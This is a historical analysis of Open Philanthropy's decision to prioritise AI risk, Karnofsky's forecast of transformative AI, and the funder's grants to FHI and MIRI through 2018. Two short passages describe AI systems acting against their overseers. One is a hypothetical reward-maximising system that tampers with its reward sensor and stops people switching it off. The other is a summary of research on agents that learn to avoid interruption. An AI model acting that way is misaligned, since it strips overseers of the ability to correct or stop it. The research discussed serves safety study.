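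- it can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit with causing such a change
- it can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of total wages, at roughly the cost of employing people
- it is itself the main cause of such a change, for example as a system of surveillance or autonomous weapons

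This category is broader than Bostrom's superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. A system that could read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if it lacked most other human abilities. Karnofsky wanted to include such systems because their risks could differ from those of superintelligence. Including them also affected his forecast, since the technology is more likely to arrive early if there are many ways to develop it.

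The condition about jobs is fairly easy to check, but the other two depend on what people eventually credit with changing the world, and people may take decades to agree on that.

### The probability and how firmly he held it

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also yield a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

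He attached no numbers to "fairly" and "highly", but suppose they meant 75% and 95%. There is then a 75% chance that the ideal answer is at least 10%, and a further 20% chance that it lies between 1% and 10%. Taking the lowest value in each range, and zero for the remaining 5%, the average is

0.75 × 10% + 0.20 × 1% = 7.7%

On these numbers, his doubts about the figure would not have lowered it much.

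Karnofsky had long refused to act on tiny probabilities that people defended only by saying nobody could rule them out. He argued that this case was different because he had looked for evidence that could have lowered his estimate. It would have been lower if his technical advisers had found more unsolved problems, or if expert surveys had pointed to much later dates. He also gave low probabilities to other technologies, such as a 5% or lower chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

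He wrote that without the forecast, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but the funder would not have ranked it so highly.

### Surveys, trends and false alarms

Karnofsky gave expert surveys little weight, but he discussed them first because he thought many readers would expect them to be the best evidence. Muehlhauser, formerly of MIRI, had reviewed the surveys for the funder and found only one without an obvious selection problem. Respondents to most of the others were not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or met no objective standard.

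Müller and Bostrom carried out the survey he preferred while at FHI and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked 100 of the most-cited living AI researchers when they expected a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The respondents gave a year for each of three levels of probability.

| Probability of such a machine | Median year | Mean year |
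|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

Both years in the first row fall within the 20 years that Karnofsky was considering, and the question mostly set a higher bar than his definition of transformative AI. But only 29 of the 100 researchers replied, and the invitation's mention of Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence may have affected which ones did.

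The averages also leave out anyone who ticked "never". Across the four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed, 28 of 170 respondents ticked it for the 90% level. Karnofsky's conclusion that the survey implied a 90% chance well within 200 years is therefore too strong.

The answers also depend on who is asked and what they are asked. Müller and Bostrom reprinted a poll of attendees at a 2006 AI conference, who were asked for the earliest date when machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 50 were "more than 50 years" and another 50 were "never". Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a harder test than doing most jobs, and Muehlhauser did not consider conference attendance an objective way to choose experts.

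Karnofsky's main complaint was that respondents to these surveys had probably answered without much thought. Some might expect fast progress out of enthusiasm for the subject, while others might expect slow progress because they were extrapolating from decades when the field had much less money and fewer researchers. Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to choose a date 10 to 50 years away, because anything sooner seems unreasonable and anything later seems overconfident. In a chart of past forecasts, the median predicted date had moved about one year later for every year that passed.

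Extrapolating trends did not help much either. The usual method is to estimate how much computation a human brain does and work out when a computer of that power will be affordable. By one estimate such power already cost about $3 an hour, while others gave dates from 2019 to 2087. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be a harder problem than hardware. In an example he quoted, computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could find its own energy and help others build a home.

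Some people told Karnofsky to discount all such forecasts because AI researchers had raised false hopes before. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and found that the hype peaked from 1956 to 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs, not machines with general human abilities. Karnofsky accepted that he might well have believed the early forecasts, but thought one period of hype was only a modest reason to distrust later researchers.

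### The advisers' judgement

Karnofsky relied most on evidence from long discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and all were early in their careers.

The discussions started from the recent success of deep learning. In an annual image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's error rate of 5.1%. On a standard set of speech recordings, the transcription error rate fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four of five games.

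Deep learning had contributed to all three results, which suggested that one general method might work for many tasks. A few general methods might be enough to match the brain if it reuses a few algorithms, but researchers may need a very large number of specialised discoveries if it uses a different algorithm for every skill. Karnofsky thought the evidence was compatible with both possibilities. He took seriously the possibility that deep learning and perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality would produce transformative AI.

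To examine how soon transformative AI might be developed, the advisers listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Open Philanthropy brought in three more early-career researchers, and the six refined the list together. It was not clear that the list was very long or that any problem on it required decades of trial and error, although some, such as learning from unlabelled data, could turn out to be very difficult. Many of the problems might also have overlapping solutions. The participants' estimates together suggested at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

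It is hard for an outsider to judge this evidence. People who volunteer for speculative discussions about advanced AI may expect faster progress than their colleagues, a bias that Karnofsky had noticed in the surveys. He acknowledged that the list may also have been short because nobody in the group had thought of the missing problems. He published neither the list nor the individual estimates, and did not expect readers to share his trust in people they had never met. His preference for this evidence was still reasonable, since the advisers had spent months breaking the question into parts and most survey respondents had probably never tried to do so.

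### The forecast ten years later

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) restated the forecast as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, so that the 20-year window would not move forward each year. Karnofsky gave the same figure in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes, along with about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's *Draft report on AI timelines*, moved her estimate from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022.

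Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that the funder had expected advanced AI far too late and had let that belief control its grants. He rejected the 10% forecast as a defence, comparing it to a passenger on a sinking ship telling the others that there is a 10% chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink as early as next week. One commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that the organisation's median estimate around 2020 was about 30 years, but thought that acting on a chance of general AI within two decades, when most people ignored it, was a great call in hindsight.

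In 2026 expectations still differed widely. Anthropic, which sells AI systems, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that if the recent trend holds, such systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. That ability would not necessarily bring change on the scale of an industrial revolution. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected general AI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. To count as general AI, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a stricter test than Karnofsky's condition about jobs.

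In 2016, Muehlhauser confidently predicted that no machine would match a typical worker's performance in 95% of American occupations within ten years. The ten years have passed, and he was apparently right, because many of those occupations are manual.

Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and a single outcome will not settle how good that forecast was. If transformative AI arrives by then, someone who gave it 50% will have assigned the right outcome five times as much probability as someone who gave it 10%. If it does not, the person who gave it 10% will have done better, having assigned the right outcome 90% rather than 50%. Both estimates are compatible with Karnofsky's "at least 10%", which was enough to justify preparing but gave little guidance on how urgently to do so.

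### The case on the three criteria

In the second post, Open Philanthropy assessed the cause on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. On importance, his two main worries were accidents and misuse, for example by a government or terrorist group with a powerful new technology. He put less emphasis on lost jobs and inequality, which he thought would probably develop gradually and leave time to respond.

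As an example of an accident, Karnofsky described a system that learns by trying to maximise a reward. DeepMind had trained such a system to play Atari games, using the score as the reward. A much more capable system acting in the outside world might discover that it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, and then stopping people from switching the system off. This would meet the goal its designers had specified without doing what they intended. The system might look safe in testing because it had not yet learned enough about the world to find this solution. In 2015 the funder's staff had mentioned such tampering mainly as a reason to doubt that an AI would take over, but he now treated it as a danger.

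On importance, Karnofsky argued that the stakes of AI more than made up for the uncertainty. A technology with a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years is as important as a cause certain to matter if its stakes are ten times as large. The best outcomes he had considered in American policy were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and he thought a change like the industrial revolution would be far larger.

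Karnofsky's 10% was the probability of transformative AI within 20 years, not of a catastrophe. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. If, for example, the probability of such an accident was 5% once transformative AI existed, the overall probability within 20 years would be 0.10 × 0.05, or one in 200. A donor would also have to estimate how much a grant could reduce that risk. Karnofsky published no figures for the probability of an accident or the effect of a grant, so he had only partly quantified his judgement that the cause was important.

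Karnofsky had more evidence on neglectedness. Companies and universities spent heavily on AI research, but few organisations concentrated on its risks, and most of those had ties to effective altruism. He gave Bostrom's work at FHI as an example. People at these organisations had little contact with mainstream AI researchers, and some of the organisations could use more money. In early 2015 he had feared that Musk's gift left no room for other donors. But Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, then a non-profit AI company, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder of similar size in the field.

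Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and by then researchers might have abandoned the methods of 2016, making safety work on them irrelevant. His new forecast weakened this objection, because methods used within 20 years are more likely to resemble existing ones. Researchers had also shown him technical problems they could work on immediately, such as how an AI system might learn people's values by observing them, or notice that its surroundings differ from its training environment.

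Even if none of this research proved useful, he thought it would help to have more people with technical training who understood the risks. This argument makes the programme less dependent on any particular prediction, but it also makes failure harder to see, since almost any grant that attracts capable people counts as progress. Dewey conceded a year later that growing the field might be the wrong strategy, though it at least gave the funder something to measure.

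### Reservations and answers

Karnofsky thought Open Philanthropy could easily do harm. He believed efforts to publicise the risks had already contributed to exaggerated media coverage, which might lead governments to regulate too early and turn AI researchers against the subject. He planned to keep emphasising AI's benefits and to seek a lot of advice before making major grants. He was also interested in funding independent analysis of when regulation would make sense, even if the analysts only argued against it for the foreseeable future.

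He also worried that the funder was in an "echo chamber", with close advisers and friends in effective altruism reinforcing its view of AI. Partly for this reason, the staff asked 35 researchers they did not know well for confidential conversations, and looked especially for sceptics. They held 25 conversations, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories.

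The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, but they generally seemed to support Open Philanthropy's aims. Their responses fit Karnofsky's earlier conclusion that the field had been inattentive, but only weakly support his view of the danger, because most of them had not examined it. A few prominent researchers who the staff thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample lacked some of the views that mattered most. Open Philanthropy reported these refusals and said the conversations had made it only slightly more positive.

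Karnofsky had no firm answer to some other objections: that AI laboratories might deal with the risks on their own, that serious accidents might be easy to prevent, or that nobody might be able to do useful work so far in advance. He replied that a philanthropist in his position should be willing to take major risks, and that Open Philanthropy would favour work likely to be useful in many scenarios. Hits-based giving allows for a high chance of failure, but that doesn't show that this particular risk was a good one.

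### Wider changes in Karnofsky's thinking

In his September 2016 retrospective, which Open Philanthropy summarised on its blog, Karnofsky explained why he had become more receptive to this kind of case. For years he had thought the people who introduced him to AI risk overestimated what they could achieve. He now considered the effective altruism community his organisation's closest thing to a peer group. Several of the community's organisations had lasted longer and seemed better run than he had expected. Conversations with key staff at MIRI and FHI had also reassured him that they rarely relied on infinitesimal probabilities. He was particularly impressed by Carl Shulman, who he thought read the literature as critically as GiveWell did.

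Open Philanthropy's choice of causes also raised his opinion of the community. Using its own criteria, the funder had picked several causes that effective altruists already favoured, including biosecurity and farm animal welfare. But the funder's staff shared the community's goals, consulted its members and recruited some of them. The two groups could easily have made the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

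Karnofsky also put less weight than before on feedback loops, his name for learning by trial and error. Donors who want to prevent a unique catastrophe get very little useful feedback, so his old view had counted against such projects. But when the staff studied 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, he was surprised by how many had come close to the founders' original vision. He also cited Bell Labs, which produced great value through long-term, high-risk research with little competition or accountability.

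Karnofsky's most striking example was Jeremy Bentham, who pioneered utilitarianism. Bentham used fairly simple reasoning to reach conclusions that many people found repugnant, including equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and an end to the criminalisation of homosexual acts. Karnofsky would have expected such a method to produce many views that look badly misguided today, but he had found no obvious ones.

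People remember successful thinkers better than failed ones, so these examples could give a false impression. Karnofsky replied that a few large foundations had each produced several successes, and that many scientists had made discoveries in more than one field. These repeated successes make pure luck less likely, but they don't show how many people reasoned as Bentham did, reached strange conclusions and were wrong.

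Third, Karnofsky became more interested in simple arguments with surprising conclusions. He had once expected investigation to expose their flaws, but now thought they deserved serious attention until somebody found one. He still thought it unwise to bet on an argument just because it seemed logical. He became quicker to investigate odd ideas, but still required investigation before giving money.

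Karnofsky acknowledged that all these changes had influenced each other. His new view of AI risk improved his opinion of the community, which made him more inclined to trust its arguments about AI. He may have counted some evidence twice, because the community's early concern about AI is a sign of good judgement only if the risk is real, which was the question he was trying to answer. He also called the importance of the cause far from settled.

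### Which causes trace to FHI

Some of the influences on the decision came from FHI, while others reached Karnofsky independently.

| Influence on the decision | FHI's part |
|---|---|
| The reception of *Superintelligence* | Bostrom wrote the book at FHI; the favourable reaction came from outside |
| The Puerto Rico conference | Bostrom spoke and several colleagues attended; the Future of Life Institute organised it |
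| Progress in deep learning | None that Karnofsky mentions |
| The forecast by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and others | None that Karnofsky mentions |
| The survey of AI researchers | Müller and Bostrom carried it out at FHI |
| Dewey's study of the field | Dewey had worked at FHI, but did the study for the funder |
| A better opinion of effective altruists | Partly conversations with FHI's staff |
| The history of philanthropy and science | None that Karnofsky mentions |

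By early 2015, the book's reception and the conference had persuaded Karnofsky that the risk was real, but he still did not know whether reducing it was a good cause for Open Philanthropy. Over the following year, the competition and Dewey's study showed him more clearly what other donors had left undone, and he also came to expect transformative AI sooner.

FHI contributed most to the first step, through Bostrom's book. Open Philanthropy might have taken that step without the book, since Karnofsky already suspected that AI researchers had simply not paid attention, but the book gave him a clear way to test that suspicion.

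The forecast mattered more to how highly the funder ranked AI in 2016, and FHI contributed little to it. Müller and Bostrom's survey was consistent with Karnofsky's figure, and he would have thought differently if it had given much later dates. But he put much more weight on the technical advisers, whom he had not met through FHI. He also deliberately made his central concept, transformative AI, broader than the superintelligence in Bostrom's book.

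The influence of individuals is harder to assign to an institution, since Shulman had ties to both FHI and MIRI, and Beckstead to both FHI and GiveWell. Karnofsky also shared a house with Beckstead, through whom he heard more of the views of other effective altruists. Karnofsky called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor, but people are poor judges of how much their friends have influenced them.

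## The first grants to FHI and the large grant of 2018

FHI had helped persuade Open Philanthropy that AI risk was real, but it was not among the first organisations the funder supported to work on it. The first AI grant went to the Future of Life Institute's competition in 2015. MIRI received one in August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A month later, FHI received its first direct grant, which was for biosecurity.

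Some of Open Philanthropy's money may have reached FHI earlier, through the competition's award to Bostrom's joint centre with Cambridge. According to *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), the centre was to develop AI policies for governments and industry leaders. But it would probably have been funded without Open Philanthropy. About eight of the 37 winning projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). The centre is unlikely to have been one of them, because its $1.5 million award was more than Open Philanthropy's whole contribution.

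In the same update, the staff wrote that they had looked briefly at six of the competition's policy and strategy projects and thought, with low confidence, that Open Philanthropy would not have wanted to fund them directly. They did not name the six, but Bostrom's centre fits the description. A month earlier, Open Philanthropy had published its case for giving FHI £1.6 million. The two judgements are compatible, because general support depends on confidence in an institute's people rather than in one project, but they suggest that the staff did not admire everything FHI proposed.

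### A biosecurity specialist

In September 2016, Open Philanthropy made a small grant of £88,922 ($115,652) to the Future of Humanity Institute to hire Piers Millett for work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness (*Future of Humanity Institute*, 2017). Millett had been acting head of the United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, and he advised the World Health Organization on research for health emergencies. The institute's *Annual Review 2016* calls him its first international policy specialist on biotechnology. By the end of the year he had taken part in nine workshops and other events, and was outlining a paper on the cost of dealing with different biological risks.

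Open Philanthropy considered this grant part of a larger one, which it made later "for logistical reasons", and published a single case for both. The order of the grants is therefore poor evidence that it preferred MIRI. Karnofsky recalled in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that, at the time, Open Philanthropy often took months to finalise and announce a grant after staff had recommended it.

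FHI also needed help less urgently than it had in 2014. It raised £1.4 million in new pledges in 2016 and grew by a third, to around 24 people, including research associates and support staff.

### The general grant of March 2017

The larger grant was £1,620,452, or $1,995,425 at the time. FHI planned to add £1 million to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on new junior staff. With Millett's grant, the total was about £1.71 million, which matches the "roughly £1.7m" FHI reported that spring.

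Open Philanthropy paid for savings rather than research because FHI's academic grants arrived in large and unpredictable amounts. At FHI's spending of about £1 million a year, the old reserves would have lasted four months and the new ones sixteen, though a year is more realistic because FHI expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy thought the money would let FHI make job offers that did not depend on a pending grant application, and promise to keep people on when one grant ended before the next began. FHI had already had trouble with both by 2014.

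For example, suppose FHI wants to hire someone for two years at £60,000 a year, and has a 50% chance of winning a grant that would cover the salary. Without reserves, it can make only a conditional offer, which a good candidate may turn down for a secure job. Reserves would let it make a firm offer at an expected cost of £60,000. An extra £1 million could pay for eight such posts even if every grant application failed.

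In its own announcement, the Future of Humanity Institute also stressed that it would depend less on "large block academic grants". It calculated that its funds and pledged income would last until early 2020 if it made three new hires and then stopped growing. Since FHI could already pay for its existing work, the much larger award of 2018 was money for expansion.

### Beckstead's case and his doubts

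Beckstead, a former FHI researcher, investigated the grant and made the case for it. He considered Bostrom a particularly original and insightful thinker about AI and other catastrophic risks. He believed that *Superintelligence* was FHI's most significant work and the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far, and that it had helped raise awareness of the subject. He called further work from Bostrom a key potential benefit of the grant.

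He was also impressed by the other researchers' breadth and philosophical sophistication, and by how closely their values matched those of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record on strategic questions about AI. It also helped that the grant was "shovel-ready", since Karnofsky had complained of a shortage of such opportunities in the field.

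FHI's collaboration with DeepMind was another point in its favour, because Open Philanthropy considered DeepMind one of the leading developers of AI. Researchers from FHI and DeepMind met weekly and held monthly seminars, alternately in Oxford and London. Their best-known joint paper of 2016 was *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. If people often stop a system that learns from rewards mid-task, it may learn to behave in ways that make interruptions less likely. Orseau and Armstrong found a way to interrupt certain kinds of agents repeatedly without teaching them to avoid interruption.

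Open Philanthropy had four reservations about FHI:

- Junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior researcher who could direct them. They had more independence, but might have chosen better projects, or carried them out better, with some guidance.
- A substantial fraction of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom himself.
- FHI had relatively little experience of policy analysis and advocacy.
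- Its technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, so its writing on these subjects might miss important points or lack credibility.

The funder expected recent hires to help with the last of these. It was pleased that some had backgrounds in machine learning, though FHI had trouble keeping such people. Jan Leike, who joined in 2016, soon left for DeepMind and remained at FHI only as a research associate.

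FHI's staff might have disputed the point about policy. In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to a House of Commons committee, which referred to it in a report on AI, and his colleagues met officials from several governments. But a government may consult philosophers without expecting them to draft regulations, so Open Philanthropy's doubt was reasonable.

Beckstead's main hope for the grant is harder to reconcile with the reservations. Bostrom already had funding for his own work, so a grant to the institute could increase his output only indirectly, for example by paying for assistants or saving him time on fundraising. FHI planned to spend the money on reserves and junior researchers. Bostrom gave junior researchers relatively little guidance, which left him more time for work such as another book. Open Philanthropy thought this was a deliberate choice and not necessarily an unreasonable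 one.

### Why more money might buy less

Open Philanthropy concluded that the impact of further funding might "scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that each extra pound would do less good than the one before.

To see why FHI might have such returns, suppose it produces 100 units of value a year on a budget of £1 million, half of them from Bostrom. Extra money does not change his half. The other half might grow in proportion to spending, or more slowly, because FHI hires the best candidates first and has few senior people to guide the rest. The table uses a square root for this slower growth, but neither the formula nor the 50% comes from Open Philanthropy.

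| Annual budget | If all output grew with spending | If Bostrom's half stays fixed | If the other half also grows only with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| £2 million | 200 | 150 | 121 |
| £5.5 million | 550 | 325 | 167 |

A donor who divided FHI's past achievements by its past budget would expect another 100 units from the second million, but in this example would get 50, or only 21. The donor would be confusing the average value of the money FHI has already spent with the value of the next grant.

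A grant with low marginal returns can still be a good one. If the best alternative produced 10 units per million, FHI would still be the better choice at 21. The example may also exaggerate the problem. Bostrom's colleagues may have helped him do his best work, in which case some of his half would grow with the institute. A funder that practises hits-based giving might also hope that one of the new junior researchers would turn out to be as good as Bostrom, a possibility that an average does not capture well.

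### How the funder judged MIRI

In 2012 Karnofsky thought that withholding money from MIRI would probably serve its mission better than giving it. Four years later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy still had "strong reservations" about the research, and it put much more effort into explaining them than it did with FHI.

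Beckstead also led this investigation, with Dewey. MIRI submitted five recent results from its Agent Foundations agenda, a programme of mathematical research on how a highly reliable AI system should reason. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, someone without a computer might reasonably give a 10% chance that the millionth digit of pi is a seven, even though the answer is already fixed. Standard probability theory offers little help here because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

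Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and a fourth technical adviser, Paul Christiano, reviewed the papers in pairs. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

The reviewers generally found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, apart from one paper. The advisers thought the five results together amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This objection was damaging because Karnofsky had made AI a priority largely because he took seriously the possibility that transformative AI would arrive that soon.

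MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research. But MIRI's argument is no reason to think the research was good, and a funder who accepted it would have to rely largely on trust. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic, which was one reason Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own verdict.

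Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, the amount at which MIRI would no longer have needed to put fundraising first. It chose $500,000 partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. It credited MIRI with describing the value alignment problem early and in detail, and wanted to compensate the staff for their time on the review. Besides its complaints about the research, it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being linked to MIRI if they worked on it.

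In October 2017, sooner than it had expected, Open Philanthropy increased its support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to $3.75 million over three years. Its write-up, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, attributes the change largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method that treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no trader with a practicable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher who was so enthusiastic.

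Logical induction was one of the five results in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, but MIRI had asked for confidentiality at the time, so only Dewey and Christiano had assessed it. An outside expert's opinion was therefore useful new evidence, although someone who consults enough experts will probably find an enthusiast. On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought there was a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had since made several other AI grants.

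FHI shared some of MIRI's weaknesses, including researchers who worked without much supervision and limited experience of machine learning. Yet its first general grant was four times as large as MIRI's, and Open Philanthropy published no comparable review of its papers. The difference in treatment may be smaller than it looks, since Open Philanthropy wrote about MIRI at length partly because it expected much interest from other donors. Referees would also have been harder to find for FHI's strategic research, which did not belong to an established discipline, and its main product was a book that many people had already judged for themselves.

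Open Philanthropy admired FHI's best work, and its main doubt was whether a larger institute would produce much more of it, whereas with MIRI it was unconvinced that the core research was valuable at all.

By the end of 2017, Open Philanthropy had recommended $4.25 million for MIRI and about $2.1 million for FHI. OpenAI received far more, with $30 million of the roughly $40 million that went to AI risk in 2017. In his review of that year, Karnofsky singled out the OpenAI grant and three grants for technical safety research, including MIRI's, but did not mention FHI.

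### The award of July 2018

The next year Open Philanthropy made a far larger commitment to FHI. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes a series of awards worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. Part of the money was firmly committed, and the rest depended on FHI's success in hiring.

The published figures vary because the funder kept revising them. In October 2018 the Oxford Martin School announced a grant of up to £13.3 million, with £6 million committed up front and the rest for recruiting staff. It was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The exact ceiling at that stage was probably £13,328,434, the figure Good Ventures gives in an entry last revised in September 2019. Open Philanthropy updated its figures again in December 2020 and January 2021. By then the ceiling was exactly £100,000 higher, and the sum committed had risen from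 $12,066,810 to $12,250,810.

The ceiling is in pounds and the commitment in dollars, so the two figures look closer than they are. At $1.30 to the pound, the rate for Millett's grant, $12,250,810 is about £9.4 million, or 70% of the ceiling, though the true share depends on the exchange rate on each date. FHI seems to have met enough of the hiring condition to raise the commitment from £6 million to more than £9 million, but about £4 million was uncommitted at the last update. Open Philanthropy did not explain why. FHI may have failed to find suitable people, or the two sides may have changed their plans.

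The money supported work on risks from advanced AI, on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and on macrostrategy, FHI's name for research on which considerations matter most for humanity's long-term future. The largest parts were for a training programme led by Cotton-Barratt and for recruiting and keeping staff in biosecurity and in FHI's Governance of AI Program. The general grant of 2017 had already paid for part of the governance programme.

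Cotton-Barratt's programme became the Research Scholars Programme. The Future of Humanity Institute advertised around six salaried posts for early-career researchers, who would have two years to explore large questions about humanity's future, with training and support. The award covered the programme's costs until 2021 and also paid for scholarships for up to eight graduate students.

Bostrom compared humanity's technological power to a galloping stallion and its wisdom to a foal on unsteady legs, and called the donation "a nice apple specifically for the foal".

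### Four and a half times the old income

The ceiling came to about £4.5 million a year if spread evenly over three years. FHI's total revenue was about £1 million a year when Open Philanthropy assessed it in 2017. Even the £6 million that Oxford announced as certain would have provided £2 million a year, twice that revenue. No earlier grant to FHI or MIRI was as large relative to the recipient's budget.

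| Award | Maximum amount | Amount per year | Recipient's annual budget at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, August 2016 | $500,000 | $500,000 | about $2 million |
| FHI, March 2017 | £1.62 million | no fixed term | about £1 million |
| MIRI, October 2017 | $3.75 million | $1.25 million | about $2.5 million |
| FHI, July 2018 | £13.43 million | £4.5 million | about £1 million in 2017 |

The $2.5 million figure is inferred from Open Philanthropy's aim to fund about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy published no such aim for FHI.

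Paying out part of the money only as FHI hired was a sensible precaution, since Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected that good people would be scarcer than money after a large gift. Open Philanthropy would keep the money if FHI could not find them, and FHI could hire the people it did find without waiting for another grant. But the condition controlled the number of hires better than their quality. FHI had a reason to recruit because it would receive several million pounds by doing so, and Open Philanthropy did not publish what counted as successful hiring or who decided.

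The 2018 grant also came with more restrictions than the 2017 grant, which was general support, most of which FHI could keep in reserve. Most of the 2018 money was for particular programmes and posts. FHI wanted to study the subjects these covered, so the restrictions were probably much lighter than those its researchers had complained of under academic and corporate funders, but Open Philanthropy now had more say in how the institute grew.

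The award was large for Open Philanthropy but not exceptional. At $1.30 to the pound, it was worth up to about $17.5 million over three years, while Open Philanthropy recommended well over $100 million in grants in 2018 alone. Karnofsky (2019), in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, did not list the award among the year's highlights. The largest AI recommendation he reported was a grant to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy classified the FHI award under global catastrophic risks in general, which may be why it did not appear under AI.

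### What became of the doubts

Open Philanthropy published only a short description of the award, without a case for it or any reservations, although this was by far its largest commitment to FHI. It also did not publish answers to the questions it had planned to ask after the 2017 grant, such as what new staff had produced, whether the reserves had been useful and how Millett's work was going. Staff may have asked these questions privately. They had completed an internal review of their AI grants in 2017, which they did not publish with the award.

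The spending plans addressed some of the old doubts. A training programme could give junior researchers the guidance they had lacked. The Governance of AI Program could build policy experience, and the biosecurity money could pay for more specialists like Millett. The largest parts of the award went to programmes that other people could run, so their success depended less on Bostrom. If Open Philanthropy expected these programmes to work as nearly separate research groups, the old estimate of sublinear returns might no longer have applied to them.

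The same plans could have made the problems worse. The Research Scholars Programme brought in more early-career researchers and promised them "lots of latitude" to explore, much the same freedom that had worried the funder. Whether they got enough guidance would depend on how much time Cotton-Barratt and other senior staff could give them. FHI had said in 2017 that it would probably spend additional money on machine learning, technical safety and AI strategy, but machine learning was not among the largest uses of the grant that Open Philanthropy named.

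Open Philanthropy never announced that it had dropped its reservations about FHI. When it recommended a further grant for doctoral positions in February 2020, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups. Only the 2017 write-up had discussed the cons in any detail, so Open Philanthropy apparently still had the same doubts when it offered to pay for an institute several times the size.

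## What the money paid for and how far FHI depended on it, 2018–2024

FHI used money from the 2018 award to grow. It had about 24 people at the end of 2016 and, by Sandberg's estimate, around 40 staff at its peak just before the pandemic, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors. By October 2019, FHI had put desks wherever they would fit in Littlegate House, its Oxford building, and people had to stand at research meetings.

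On those figures, FHI's staff grew by about two thirds, while the award offered up to four and a half times its previous yearly income. FHI could not hire people as fast as Open Philanthropy was willing to fund them.

### Scholars and doctoral students

FHI started the Research Scholars Programme partly because it had trouble recruiting. Plenty of people applied, but Sandberg recalls that the staff often found them too attached to narrow topics and uninterested in linking their work to other people's. The programme was meant to broaden such people. It had about six posts in 2018, and FHI reported four new scholars in the first three months of 2020.

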